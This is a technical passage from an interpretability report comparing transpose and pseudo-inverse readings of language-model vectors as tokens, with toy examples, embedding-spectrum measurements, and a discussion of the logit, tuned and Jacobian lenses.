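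Truncation makes the coefficients small and stable, but it gives the same reading to two vectors that differ only in the second entry. Ridge loses only part of that entry, but its result depends on the size of λ relative to the squared singular values, and λ has no natural value. When λ is far larger than all the squared singular values, the ridge coefficients become proportional to the scores. Ridge therefore covers a continuous range between the pseudo-inverse and the scores. If a reading changes a lot over this range, it depends heavily on the choice of method.

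Both remedies treat weak directions as unimportant, which is risky. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) found that removing these directions from the output matrix hurt predictions more than removing random ones. There is also no obvious place for the cutoff. In all ten models Xu measured, the largest singular value in the weakest 5% of directions was within 0.3% of the next larger one.

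PyTorch's pseudo-inverse function truncates by default, dropping singular values below a cutoff that grows with the size of the matrix. For a table of 151,936 rows in 32-bit precision, the cutoff is about 1.8% of the largest singular value, so the number of directions removed is worth checking.

### Choosing and preparing the matrix

A tied model, such as Gemma-3, has only one matrix to invert. Untied models, which include OLMo 3 at every size according to Lopardo and colleagues, have two. W_U suits questions about what a vector predicts, and W_E suits questions about which input embeddings it contains.

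Tied embedding matrices also tend to have more uneven singular values. *Representational Capacity* measured the cosine similarity between all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of models. In one group of models, nearly all of them tied, the average was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. In the other group, most similarities were close to zero. A high average means that the rows share a direction. If all rows have length 1 and their average similarity is m, that direction accounts for at least a fraction m of the sum of all squared singular values. With m = 0.3 and d = 1,600, its share would be at least 30%, compared with 0.06% if all singular values were equal.

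**Folding in the gain.** The learned weights w of the final normalisation, also called the gain, can be folded into W_U by multiplying each column by its weight. The resulting matrix, W_U diag(w), has different singular values and a different pseudo-inverse from W_U. LayerNorm needs a further step because it also subtracts the mean of the entries, which leaves the vector with no component along (1, 1, …, 1). Xu removes this direction, leaving 2,047 of the 2,048 dimensions in Pythia-1B.

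Folding can reveal directions that the model scales almost to zero. In Qwen3, a few gains are close to zero, and they produce two near-zero singular values in the 8B model and three in the 1.7B model. The vectors vary a lot along these directions. When Xu replaced the part of each vector in the weakest 5% of directions with its average, these two or three directions accounted for about 40% of the squared length of the change. Truncation is easy to justify here because a plain pseudo-inverse would divide these large components by the near-zero singular values, and they could then dominate the coefficients despite having little effect on the logits.

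Centring W_U by subtracting its mean row from every row changes the coefficients but not the predictions. The pseudo-inverse of the centred matrix gives coefficients that sum to zero, so they also rebuild h from the original rows. They are the smallest coefficients that sum to zero and rebuild h exactly. For the embedding of "cat" in the toy vocabulary, they are (0, −1, 1), which is "pets" minus "dog", with a coefficient of zero for "cat" itself.

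The effect should be much weaker when the adjustment is spread over tens of thousands of tokens, but the example shows that centring suits questions about predictions, where only differences between tokens matter, better than it suits finding the tokens that add up to h. Centring can also help with averages of embeddings. Dar and colleagues searched GPT-2's weights for topics by averaging the embeddings of related words, and subtracting the mean embedding first made the results easier to interpret.

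**Unused and duplicated tokens.** Vocabularies contain entries that a model has rarely or never seen in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) looked for them by scoring every row of the output matrix with the sum of |σᵢaᵢ| over all directions. Since σᵢaᵢ is the row's component along vᵢ, a low score means a short row. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest-scoring entries were reserved ones that decode to empty text, with scores of about 0.63 compared with an average of 9.95. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest-scoring entries included several for the same replacement character. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, many Thai, Arabic and Hebrew tokens had almost exactly the same minimum score, which suggests, but does not prove, that their rows are nearly identical.

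Rows of zeros and identical rows both distort a reading. A row of zeros always scores 0, so it ranks above every token with a negative score. Identical rows split their weight equally. They also inflate singular values, because the decomposition counts every row equally, however rarely the token occurs. A thousand copies of one row make its direction look strong even if the model never produces any of those tokens. Removing these rows before computing the pseudo-inverse avoids all three problems, and the remaining rows will normally still have rank d.

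The table should also come from the same version of the model as the vectors. Miyashita found that instruction tuning left Gemma-2-2B's output matrix almost unchanged, but several leading token patterns in Qwen2.5-1.5B changed from punctuation to words in various languages. Part of the change in Qwen may be superficial, since directions with similar singular values can mix or swap places after a small change to the matrix.

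### Spectra of real token matrices

A table of random numbers is a useful baseline because it is almost perfectly conditioned when V is much larger than d. For independent entries and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (50,257 × 768), random matrix theory predicts a condition number of about 1.3, so scores and coefficients would be nearly proportional. Training makes the singular values less equal and seems to change output tables more than input tables. In an untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 training steps, the input embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output embeddings.

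*How Does Attention Help?* (2026) examined the trained embedding matrix of the smallest GPT-2 model after subtracting its mean row from every row. About 10 to 30 singular values were clearly larger than the rest, which formed a fairly flat bulk. The bulk closely matched a prediction for random noise, but that prediction used a covariance estimated from the same matrix, so the match is weak evidence that the bulk directions carry no information.

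Miyashita's study of output matrices shows how much the largest singular values vary between models. The last column of the table gives the squared ratio of the 1st to the 20th singular value, which is the factor by which the 1st pattern's weight relative to the 20th is greater in the scores than in the coefficients.

| Model | V × d | 1st σ | 2nd σ | 20th σ | (1st/20th)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
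| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 × 2,880 | 21.8 | 11.4 | 5.1 | about 18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 × 1,536 | 135.4 | 22.9 | 14.3 | about 90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 × 2,304 | 409.7 | 107.2 | about 32 | about 160 |

The two smaller models tie their input and output embeddings, and GPT-OSS does not. This fits the pattern in *Representational Capacity*, but three models are too few to establish it. Miyashita did not centre the matrices, so the large first singular values may mostly reflect the mean row.

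Miyashita also interprets the patterns. The leading one in GPT-OSS has its largest entries at punctuation and common words. The leading one in Gemma has its largest entries at English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, which Miyashita takes as a sign that the training data contains many digitised old books. That inference is shaky because Miyashita lists only one end of each pattern. Which end counts as the "top" is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of aᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged.

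Xu's measurements of the smallest singular values are more reassuring. After folding and centring, the weakest 5% of directions in the Pythia, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models had a mean squared singular value of 0.31 to 0.41 times the overall average. Their typical singular value is thus about 0.6 times the root mean square, so the pseudo-inverse amplifies them only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as a direction whose singular value equals the root mean square. Apart from the near-zero directions in Qwen3, these matrices are not close to losing rank, and most of the imbalance is among the largest singular values.

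This seems to conflict with *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025), which reports a steep drop in the singular values of several embedding tables and an effective rank well below d. However, a table with a low effective rank can still have rank d and an exact left inverse, because effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread, and a few very large ones can make it low.

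Token frequency is one possible explanation for the large values. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the variances of the embeddings along their main directions follow the same kind of power law as token frequencies. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports measurements linking both the strongest and the weakest directions of the unembedding to frequent tokens, which suggests that frequency affects the small values too.

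### Why an "invertible" language model does not help

"Invertible" has a different meaning in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026), which proves that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token position. A map is called injective if different inputs never share an output. The theorem covers standard decoder-only transformers, the type described in this report, with a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length. It assumes smooth components (strictly, real-analytic ones), starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

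In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two different prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero, which random weights have probability zero of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They also show that gradient descent does not move a region of weights with positive volume into the measure-zero set.

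They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Exceptions are possible if, for example, two tokens have identical input embeddings, or if quantisation rounds the model's numbers.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the result to recover prompts. It needs the vectors at every position of one layer. At each position, starting with the first, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose vector matches. For a prompt of T tokens, this takes at most T × V trials. SIPIT tolerates errors in the vectors as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

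Token coefficients are still not unique. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so they can all map to distinct vectors, even in one dimension. But lists of coefficients fill a V-dimensional space that Eᵀ maps into only d dimensions, so different lists can produce the same vector. In the toy vocabulary, the three tokens have different embeddings, which makes the map from single tokens to vectors injective, yet each embedding can be written exactly as a combination of token embeddings in infinitely many ways.

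Injectivity also doesn't make the coefficients meaningful. SIPIT identifies a prompt by running the model on candidates and comparing the results, without expressing a vector as a sum of token embeddings. The theorem holds even at initialisation, so an untrained network with random weights also maps different prompts to different vectors.

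## Choosing between the transpose and the pseudo-inverse

The pseudo-inverse coefficients of a vector y are Py, where P = E(EᵀE)⁻¹. EᵀP is the identity matrix, so these coefficients rebuild y exactly. Using E, the transpose of Eᵀ, in place of P gives the token scores Ey, which generally do not rebuild y when used as weights.

Dar and colleagues, who proposed reading all the weights of a transformer as tokens, used the transpose for nearly everything they interpreted because people read only the top of a list of tokens. They had started with the pseudo-inverse, which exactness seems to favour.

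### Weights as interactions between tokens

The inner product of two vectors is the sum, over all tokens, of the token's score in one vector times its coefficient in the other. With pseudo-inverse coefficients, this identity is

x · y = (Ex) · (Py)

In the toy vocabulary, take x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), whose inner product is 5. The scores of x are (1, 2, 3) and the coefficients of y are (5/3, −1/3, 4/3), and their dot product is 5/3 − 2/3 + 4 = 5. The scores of y, (3, 1, 4), and the coefficients of x, (0, 1, 1), also give 5. The dot product of the two score vectors is 17. Multiplying scores by scores gives the inner product, up to a constant factor, for every x and y only if EᵀE is a multiple of the identity.

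Dar and colleagues apply the identity to each part of a transformer. An MLP neuron has two weight vectors, a key k and a value v. The inner product k · h determines how strongly the neuron responds to the residual stream, and the neuron adds v, multiplied by the strength of that response, to the stream. If the scores Eh are a meaningful description of h, the identity pairs them with the key's coefficients, Pk. Since v becomes part of h, it is read the same way, as Ev.

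An attention head has two matrices of d rows and d columns. W_QK determines how much attention one position pays to another. For the vector x at the current position and the vector y at an earlier one, the strength of attention before the softmax depends on

xᵀW_QK y = (Ex)ᵀ (P W_QK Pᵀ) (Ey)

The matrix in the middle has one row and one column per token, so each entry is a weight for a pair of tokens. W_VO determines what the head passes on. It turns the vector x at the attended position into the output xᵀW_VO, and the scores of this output are

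xᵀW_VO Eᵀ = (Ex)ᵀ (P W_VO Eᵀ)

Here, too, the middle matrix links pairs of tokens, this time an input token and an output token. For GPT-2 it has about 2.5 billion entries. The entries are far from independent, because a head's W_VO has rank at most 64 in GPT-2 medium, the version Dar and colleagues mostly studied.

| Part of the model | What it does | Exact reading | Reading with the transpose |
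|---|---|---|---|
| MLP key k | responds to h | Pk | Ek |
| MLP value v | adds to h | Ev | Ev |
| W_QK | compares two positions | P W_QK Pᵀ | E W_QK Eᵀ |
| W_VO | turns an attended vector into an output | P W_VO Eᵀ | E W_VO Eᵀ |

These formulas leave out biases and normalisation. Dar and colleagues justify this by arguing that normalisation changes a vector's length, not its direction, but this ignores the learned weights that GPT-2 uses to rescale each entry. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick compared the weights of the smallest GPT-2 with its vocabulary, and had to apply a layer's own normalisation to all token embeddings before some of the comparisons worked.

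### Why the exact inverse lost

The identity requires a sum over the whole vocabulary. A person looks at perhaps 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and the sum over those 50 can be far from the true inner product.

The toy example shows how this can fail. Suppose a reader keeps only the top token of each list. For x = (1, 2) the highest score belongs to "pets", and for y = (3, 1) the largest coefficient belongs to "cat". The shortened lists share no token, so their product is 0, although the true value is 5. If the reader uses scores for both vectors, "pets" tops both lists and the product is 3 · 4 = 12. That is too large, but it shows that the two vectors have something in common.

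Dar and colleagues turned this into a criterion, keep-k robust invertibility. Let keep-k be the operation that leaves the k largest entries of a list as they are and sets the others to zero. A matrix Q is a good substitute for P if

keep-k(Ex) · keep-k(Qy) ≈ x · y

for typical vectors x and y. They drew 300 random vectors from a normal distribution, used GPT-2 medium's embedding matrix with k = 1,000, and compared the two sides by cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs. The pseudo-inverse scored 0.10 and the transpose 0.83.

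The meaning of these scores is a little unclear. The cosine similarity of two single numbers is always 1 or −1. If we take the description literally, a score of 0.83 therefore means that the shortened product had the right sign for about 92% of pairs, and 0.10 means 55%, barely better than chance. If Dar and colleagues instead compared the whole list of shortened products with the whole list of true ones, the scores are closer to correlations. Either way, multiplying all the shortened products by the same positive number doesn't change the score, which helps the transpose because its products are usually too large or too small.

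The ranking also depends on k, the vectors and the model. Further tests used k from 10 to 30,000 and two more kinds of vectors, MLP values and hidden states (values of h from actual texts). In GPT-2 medium, the transpose was better at small k for all three kinds of vectors, but the pseudo-inverse was better at large k. Some reversal is inevitable because the pseudo-inverse is exact once k reaches the size of the vocabulary. The transpose is therefore better for a list of a few dozen tokens, and the pseudo-inverse for a computation that uses the whole vocabulary.

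Hidden states were the only vectors for which the pseudo-inverse did about as well as the transpose at small k, and the only ones for which the transpose still did well at large k. Dar and colleagues don't explain this. A possible reason is that hidden states tend to point in similar directions, so most of their inner products are large and positive, and even a crude approximation gets the sign right. If so, the test on hidden states is too easy to reveal much about either method.

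GPT-2 base gave similar results to GPT-2 medium, but GPT-2 large did not. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse's score jumped up and down as k changed, but it was higher than the transpose's for most values of k. Dar and colleagues still recommend the transpose because it is more predictable. The evidence against the pseudo-inverse therefore comes from two sizes of one model family, and the results from a third size partly contradict it. The criterion also tests only whether shortened lists preserve inner products, which a list can do even if its tokens don't describe anything the model represents.

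### What the transpose tells a reader

A second argument for the transpose does not depend on shortened lists. Suppose that h is a sum of token rows with weights cⱼ. Then

k · h = Σⱼ cⱼ (eⱼ · k)

and eⱼ · k is token j's score in the key. The score is thus the amount by which the neuron's input rises for each unit of token j's row in h. Dar and colleagues describe the key as a detector, and Ek lists how strongly the detector responds to each token. This is the identity again with the roles swapped, so the reading is exact as long as the coefficients are on the side of the hidden state.

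The same holds for attention heads. Suppose a toy head's W_VO moves the first entry of a vector into second place and discards the rest. It turns "cat", (1, 0), into "dog", (0, 1), and turns "dog" into the zero vector. In the transpose's matrix, E W_VO Eᵀ, the row for "dog" is (0, 0, 0), as expected for a head that outputs zero for "dog". In the exact matrix, P W_VO Eᵀ, that row is (0, −1/3, −1/3), which looks as if the head suppresses "dog" and "pets" whenever it attends to "dog".

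The exact matrix operates on complete score lists. The embedding of "dog" has the scores (0, 1, 1), so applying the matrix always adds the row for "dog" to the row for "pets", which is (0, 1/3, 1/3), and the two rows cancel. A single entry of the exact matrix therefore does not describe the head's effect on a single token, while an entry of E W_VO Eᵀ does, apart from normalisation.

Readable tokens at the top of Ek therefore show what would activate the neuron, but they are not a decomposition of k. In the toy vocabulary, a key of (1, −1) scores 1 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and 0 for "pets". Among vectors of length 1, the neuron responds most to a "cat" component combined with a negative "dog" component. No single token has that direction, so calling the neuron a "cat" detector because "cat" tops the list would miss the "dog" component. Tokens are also unusual inputs for any layer after the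 first. By the middle of the network, h contains the outputs of many blocks, and a neuron may respond mainly to directions that are not close to any token row.

### The original evidence

Dar and colleagues supported their framework with several experiments on GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Their most striking results come from a handful of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads, for which they listed the 50 token pairs with the largest entries in E W_VO Eᵀ. One head in layer 21 links the beginnings of names to whole names, such as "Hug" and "Hughes". Another, in layer 20, links prepositions to nouns that often follow them, such as "on" and "behalf". A head in layer 19 pairs the first letter of a word with its last token, such as "G" and "vernment".

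Pairs as specific as these are unlikely to be accidents. But Dar and colleagues chose the heads by hand, and for some lists they removed pairs of identical tokens or kept only tokens that occur in a collection of film reviews. The lists therefore show that some heads are readable, but not how many. The researchers do give a rough figure for MLPs, where about 5% of neurons had a key and a value that shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. The published MLP examples come from that group.

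Dar and colleagues ran a more systematic test with GPT-2 medium on 60 IMDB film reviews. At every position and layer, they took the most active weight vectors and measured what share of the hidden state's top 100 tokens appeared in the top 100 of at least one of them. The share was higher than for randomly chosen hidden states. Some of this overlap follows from arithmetic, since the model adds active MLP values to the hidden state, which moves its token scores towards theirs. The overlap for keys is more informative, though a key is active because it has a large inner product with its input vector. The test used the transpose for both the hidden states and the weight vectors, so it cannot help to choose between the transpose and the pseudo-inverse.

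One result fits the framework badly. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of GPT-2 base to classify reviews as positive or negative, then read the changes in the weights as tokens. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared often for the MLP keys and the attention query, key and value matrices, but did not appear for the MLP values or the attention output matrices. The case for reading a vector with E is strongest for these last two, because they write directly to the residual stream.

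In the BERT experiment, Dar and colleagues compared two versions of the model that differed only in their random starting weights. They computed token scores for each version's weight vectors, correlated the score lists, and matched each layer of one version to a layer of the other. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number. Without the token scores, the matches looked random. We should expect this if the two versions learned similar functions in differently rotated vector spaces, since rotating the whole space changes a vector's entries but not its inner products with the token rows. The result is good evidence that score lists are a common coordinate system for models with the same vocabulary. But the experiment used whole lists, so it provides little evidence about whether the top few tokens describe a weight vector well.

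The last experiment did use the pseudo-inverse. Its aim was "stitching", which means running the first part of one model and the last part of another. Model A was GPT-2 medium and model B was GPT-2 base, with its top three layers trained on film reviews as before. To carry a hidden state across, Dar and colleagues computed its token scores in A and then used the pseudo-inverse to find the vector in B whose scores come closest:

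h_B = E_B⁺ E_A h_A

Nobody reads the intermediate list of scores, so there is no need to shorten it, and the exact inverse is the natural choice. The combined model then classified reviews with no further training. In 3 of 11 runs with different random seeds, it reached about 70% accuracy when the hidden state came from one of A's top layers. The other eight runs were not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The successes show that the scores can carry usable information from one model to another, but since most runs failed, they are weak evidence that all transformers operate in a common space.

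### Later tests on newer models

These results date from 2022 and concern models that were small even then. Researchers have since tested reading weights as tokens on larger models, nearly always with the transpose.

The most thorough test for attention heads is in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024), which studied six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. Most of these models have separate input and output embeddings, so the researchers computed W_E W_VO W_Uᵀ, with the input embedding on the side the head reads from and the unembedding on the side it writes to. They began with 20 relations, such as country to capital, and collected known token pairs for each, rather than looking for readable lists. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs whose second token is among the top entries in the first token's row of this matrix,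 usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama.

To check these scores, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at which tokens each head's actual output promoted. For most relations in Llama-3.1 8B, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.95 across heads when each head saw only the word. The correlation was lower for some relations, such as "word to last letter", where it was 0.67 and fell to 0.36 when the heads could also attend to the rest of the prompt. Both measures use W_U to decide what a head promotes, so their agreement shows that the weights predict the head's output but does not validate reading that output as tokens.

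Removing heads is a stronger test. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores from Pythia 12B, the model's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while its accuracy on unrelated tasks did not fall. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy at naming capitals at 95%. The effects were less specific for other relations. Removing the heads for comparatives ("fast" to "faster") cut accuracy from 91% to 20%, but it also cut accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models, though for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than both the effect of removing random heads and the effect on control tasks.

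The study also undermines Dar and colleagues' method of selecting token pairs. The largest entries of the token-pair matrix favour tokens with long rows, and they can all come from a few input tokens. Elhelo and Geva instead looked for the tokens whose embeddings W_VO lengthens most, relative to their original length, and then read the top outputs for those tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the two selections overlapped by only 1% on average (shared pairs divided by all pairs in either selection). A readable list of the 50 largest entries can therefore be a poor summary of the head.

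With their own selection, GPT-4o found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, but in only 20% to 60% of those in the early and last layers. Human judges found that GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed.

Neurons have proved harder to read. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, a short blog post, applies the transpose to the values of the first 20 neurons in one late layer. One neuron's top four tokens are all forms of "coming", with inner products of up to 0.31. Another neuron's top tokens are "hazi", "unders" and "Lak", with inner products of no more than 0.08. Most of the clearly aligned neurons are in the later layers.

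A neuron with an incoherent token list may respond to several unrelated things. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate them in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Their method, ROTATE, searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions that score high for a few tokens and close to zero for the rest. After finding one, it hides the tokens responsible and searches again, 50 times in all. To test a direction, they had a language model describe it and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. The direction passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the first group. In two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, between 46% and 71% of directions passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

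They also tried a simpler method on Gemma-2-2B, which takes the top tokens from the neuron's ordinary score list, hides them and takes the next ones. It did no better than chance. It failed because it treats successive parts of one mixed list as separate concepts. The transpose doesn't explain the failure, since ROTATE also uses it to compute scores.

Conversely, a vector whose nearest tokens are unreadable can still affect what the model does. McCormick ran GPT-2 on the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run" and, for each head, computed the vector that later positions are compared with to determine how much they attend to a given word. For "baseball" in one head of layer 9, this vector's nearest tokens looked meaningless, yet the attention the word received followed a sensible pattern. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods,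 accordingly classifies token projection as correlational evidence and recommends using it to find hypotheses, then following up with experiments that change the model.

### The covariance-based inner product

Scores and coefficients both rely on ordinary inner products, which arguably have no special meaning in a language model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that the training loss depends on the model only through its output probabilities. Multiplying every row of W_U by an invertible matrix A, and every final hidden state by the inverse of Aᵀ, leaves all logits the same but can change the lengths and angles among the token rows. The training objective therefore gives no reason to prefer one version of the geometry to another.

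This affects the two readings differently. In the toy vocabulary, h = (1, 1) has scores of (1, 1, 2) and coefficients of (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), so "pets" is first on both lists. Now double the first entry of every token row and halve the first entry of h. The rows become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and h becomes (1/2, 1). The scores are still (1, 1, 2), but the coefficients are now (−1/6, 7/12, 5/12), and "dog" has overtaken "pets". The two versions make identical predictions, yet the pseudo-inverse gives different readings of the same state. (A real model has less freedom than this, because its final normalisation restricts which hidden states are possible.)

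Park and colleagues look for an inner product that does reflect meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. English versus French and male versus female are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all such pairs orthogonal. To find it they assume that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of the other. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

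⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U. Equivalently, one can multiply every row by Σ^(−1/2), a step known as whitening, and take ordinary inner products afterwards, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes.

If the rows of E are centred, EᵀE equals VΣ, so each pseudo-inverse coefficient of a vector is its covariance-based inner product with the token's row, divided by V. The coefficients therefore have a justification that does not depend on least squares, but it covers only vectors of the same type as the token rows, such as the difference between the rows of "queen" and "king". If u and v are both of this type, A cancels out of uᵀΣ⁻¹v. A final hidden state transforms in the opposite way, so its plain score stays the same instead.

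Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, multiplying a concept's direction among the token rows by Σ⁻¹ gives the direction to add to a hidden state to change that concept without changing separable ones. Scores are therefore the natural way to read a final hidden state, and the inverse is useful for deciding how to change it.

The evidence that this geometry captures meaning is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) supports it, reporting that an attempt to learn interpretable directions from an unembedding matrix produced directions with no coherent meaning when whitening was omitted. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Whitening spreads the token rows evenly over all directions, and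 in a space with thousands of dimensions even unrelated vectors are then nearly orthogonal. An inner product close to zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separable.

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this more directly by using a rotation to carry concept directions from one language to another, with and without whitening first. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases. When they repeated the test with a fake covariance matrix that had the right eigenvalues (the variances along its main directions) but random directions, whitening won in 51.0% of cases. The specific directions in Σ therefore made no measurable difference on this task.

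The other main result from Acharya and colleagues bears on this choice. They computed directions for 27 concepts from the hidden states of word pairs and found that these directions lie mostly where the token rows vary little. Random directions also do so to some extent, because a few directions account for much of the token rows' variance, but in 13 of the 17 models the concept directions did so more than random directions of the same length. Differences between token rows showed the opposite pattern in the four models tested.

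Directions in which the rows vary little have small singular values. The transpose multiplies by these values to produce scores, while the pseudo-inverse divides by them to produce coefficients. Reading a hidden state with the transpose may therefore play down the directions that distinguish these concepts. The pseudo-inverse amplifies these directions, along with any noise in them, but Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the resulting tokens are easier to interpret. The effect also depends on depth. On their scale, 0 means that a concept is spread over the directions in proportion to variance, and negative values mean a shift towards low-variance directions. The average was −0.009 for the input embeddings, −0.17 at the first layer and about −0.30 near the middle of the network.

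## Reading the middle layers

At each position, a model applies its unembedding W_U only to the normalised output of the last layer, and training fits the rows of W_U to that output alone. Reading a vector from a middle layer with W_U therefore assumes that a direction that raises the score of "cat" after the last layer already represents "cat" at the middle layer.

In the toy vocabulary, suppose a middle layer holds the vector (−1, 2) and the remaining layers swap its two entries. The final vector is (2, −1), which gives scores of (2, −1, 1), so the model predicts "cat". Scoring the middle vector directly gives (−1, 2, 1), which ranks "dog" first. The pseudo-inverse doesn't help, since its coefficients for the middle vector are (−4/3, 5/3, 1/3), which also rank "dog" first.

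### The logit lens

The logit lens depends on this assumption at every layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the output step of GPT-2 XL to the vectors after each layer and printed the top token. This first version left out the learned weights of the final normalisation. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave guesses of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then approached the final prediction. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", and the final prediction was "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

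The input token, by contrast, dropped out of the top guesses after the first layer. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 XL correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the reading only in the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the word kept a high rank for much longer. Attention plausibly copied it from there late in the computation, in which case no reading of the later position could have found it earlier.

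Residual connections and weight decay could explain why the logit lens works. With residual connections, each block adds to its input instead of replacing it, so a layer can easily leave a direction unchanged. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights during training. Ten changes of 0.1 have squares that add up to 0.1, while a single change of 1 has a square of 1, so the penalty favours many small steps over one large one.

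Neither feature guarantees that the middle layers will be readable, and nostalgebraist gives a counterexample. A model could rotate its vectors by a different amount at each layer and still perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2. No information would be lost, but the logit lens would return gibberish. Residual connections make such a rotation difficult, though not impossible, because a block has to add Rh − h to turn h into a rotated vector Rh. For a quarter turn, this addition is about 1.4 times as long as h.

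John Hewitt takes the objection further in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. A late vector is the sum of all earlier block outputs, so it is linear in those outputs. But if someone adds a vector v at one layer, the vector at a later layer does not simply change by v. Every block in between receives a different input, and its output changes nonlinearly because of the MLP's nonlinear function, the normalisation and attention to other positions. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same trivial sense, because its late vector equals the latest output times 1 plus all earlier outputs times 0.

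That comparison leaves out one effect of the residual connection, which is that the derivative of a block's output with respect to its input becomes I + A instead of A, where A is the derivative of what the block adds. If A is small in every block, a change in the middle of the network reaches the last layer nearly intact. But nothing in the architecture keeps A small, so Hewitt's conclusion still holds that using the logit lens on a model requires evidence from that model, and that having a residual stream is not enough.

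That evidence varies between models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens in 2023, found that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. They also found that it favours certain tokens and is unreliable in early layers. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) describes a model that resembles the rotation counterexample. Oskin built it from units with outputs between 0 and 1 to make them easier to interpret. In the middle layers, the units' writes to the residual stream were unreadable with W_U, but a separate correction for each layer made the computation visible several layers earlier. Oskin attributes this to a rotated frame, although the correction's success does not prove that the change was purely a rotation.

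### Two ways to correct for the layer

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both apply a map to h before the final normalisation and W_U. They differ in how they find the map.

The tuned lens uses an affine map, which multiplies h by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

For each layer ℓ, the training procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on ordinary text. At each position, record h at layer ℓ and the model's final probabilities for the next token.
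2. Compute the lens's probabilities from h.
3. Adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the KL divergence between the two distributions, a measure of their difference that is zero when they are identical. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat over many texts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no training objective. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The procedure for J_ℓ is as follows.

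1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the vectors.
2. For each of the d entries of the final vector, add up that entry over all positions. Use backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, to find how the sum depends on h at each position of layer ℓ. Since a vector cannot affect earlier positions, this covers its effects on the present position and all later ones.
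3. Average over the positions of h. The result is a matrix of d rows and d columns.
4. Repeat for 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data, and average the matrices.

In a formula, J_ℓ is the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t. (Adding up the later positions instead of averaging them changes J_ℓ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.) The reading is then

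J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, then J_ℓ h = h and the formula becomes the logit lens. In the toy example, where the later layers swap the two entries of every vector, every derivative is the matrix [0 1; 1 0]. Multiplying (−1, 2) by this matrix gives (2, −1), so "cat" ranks first again.

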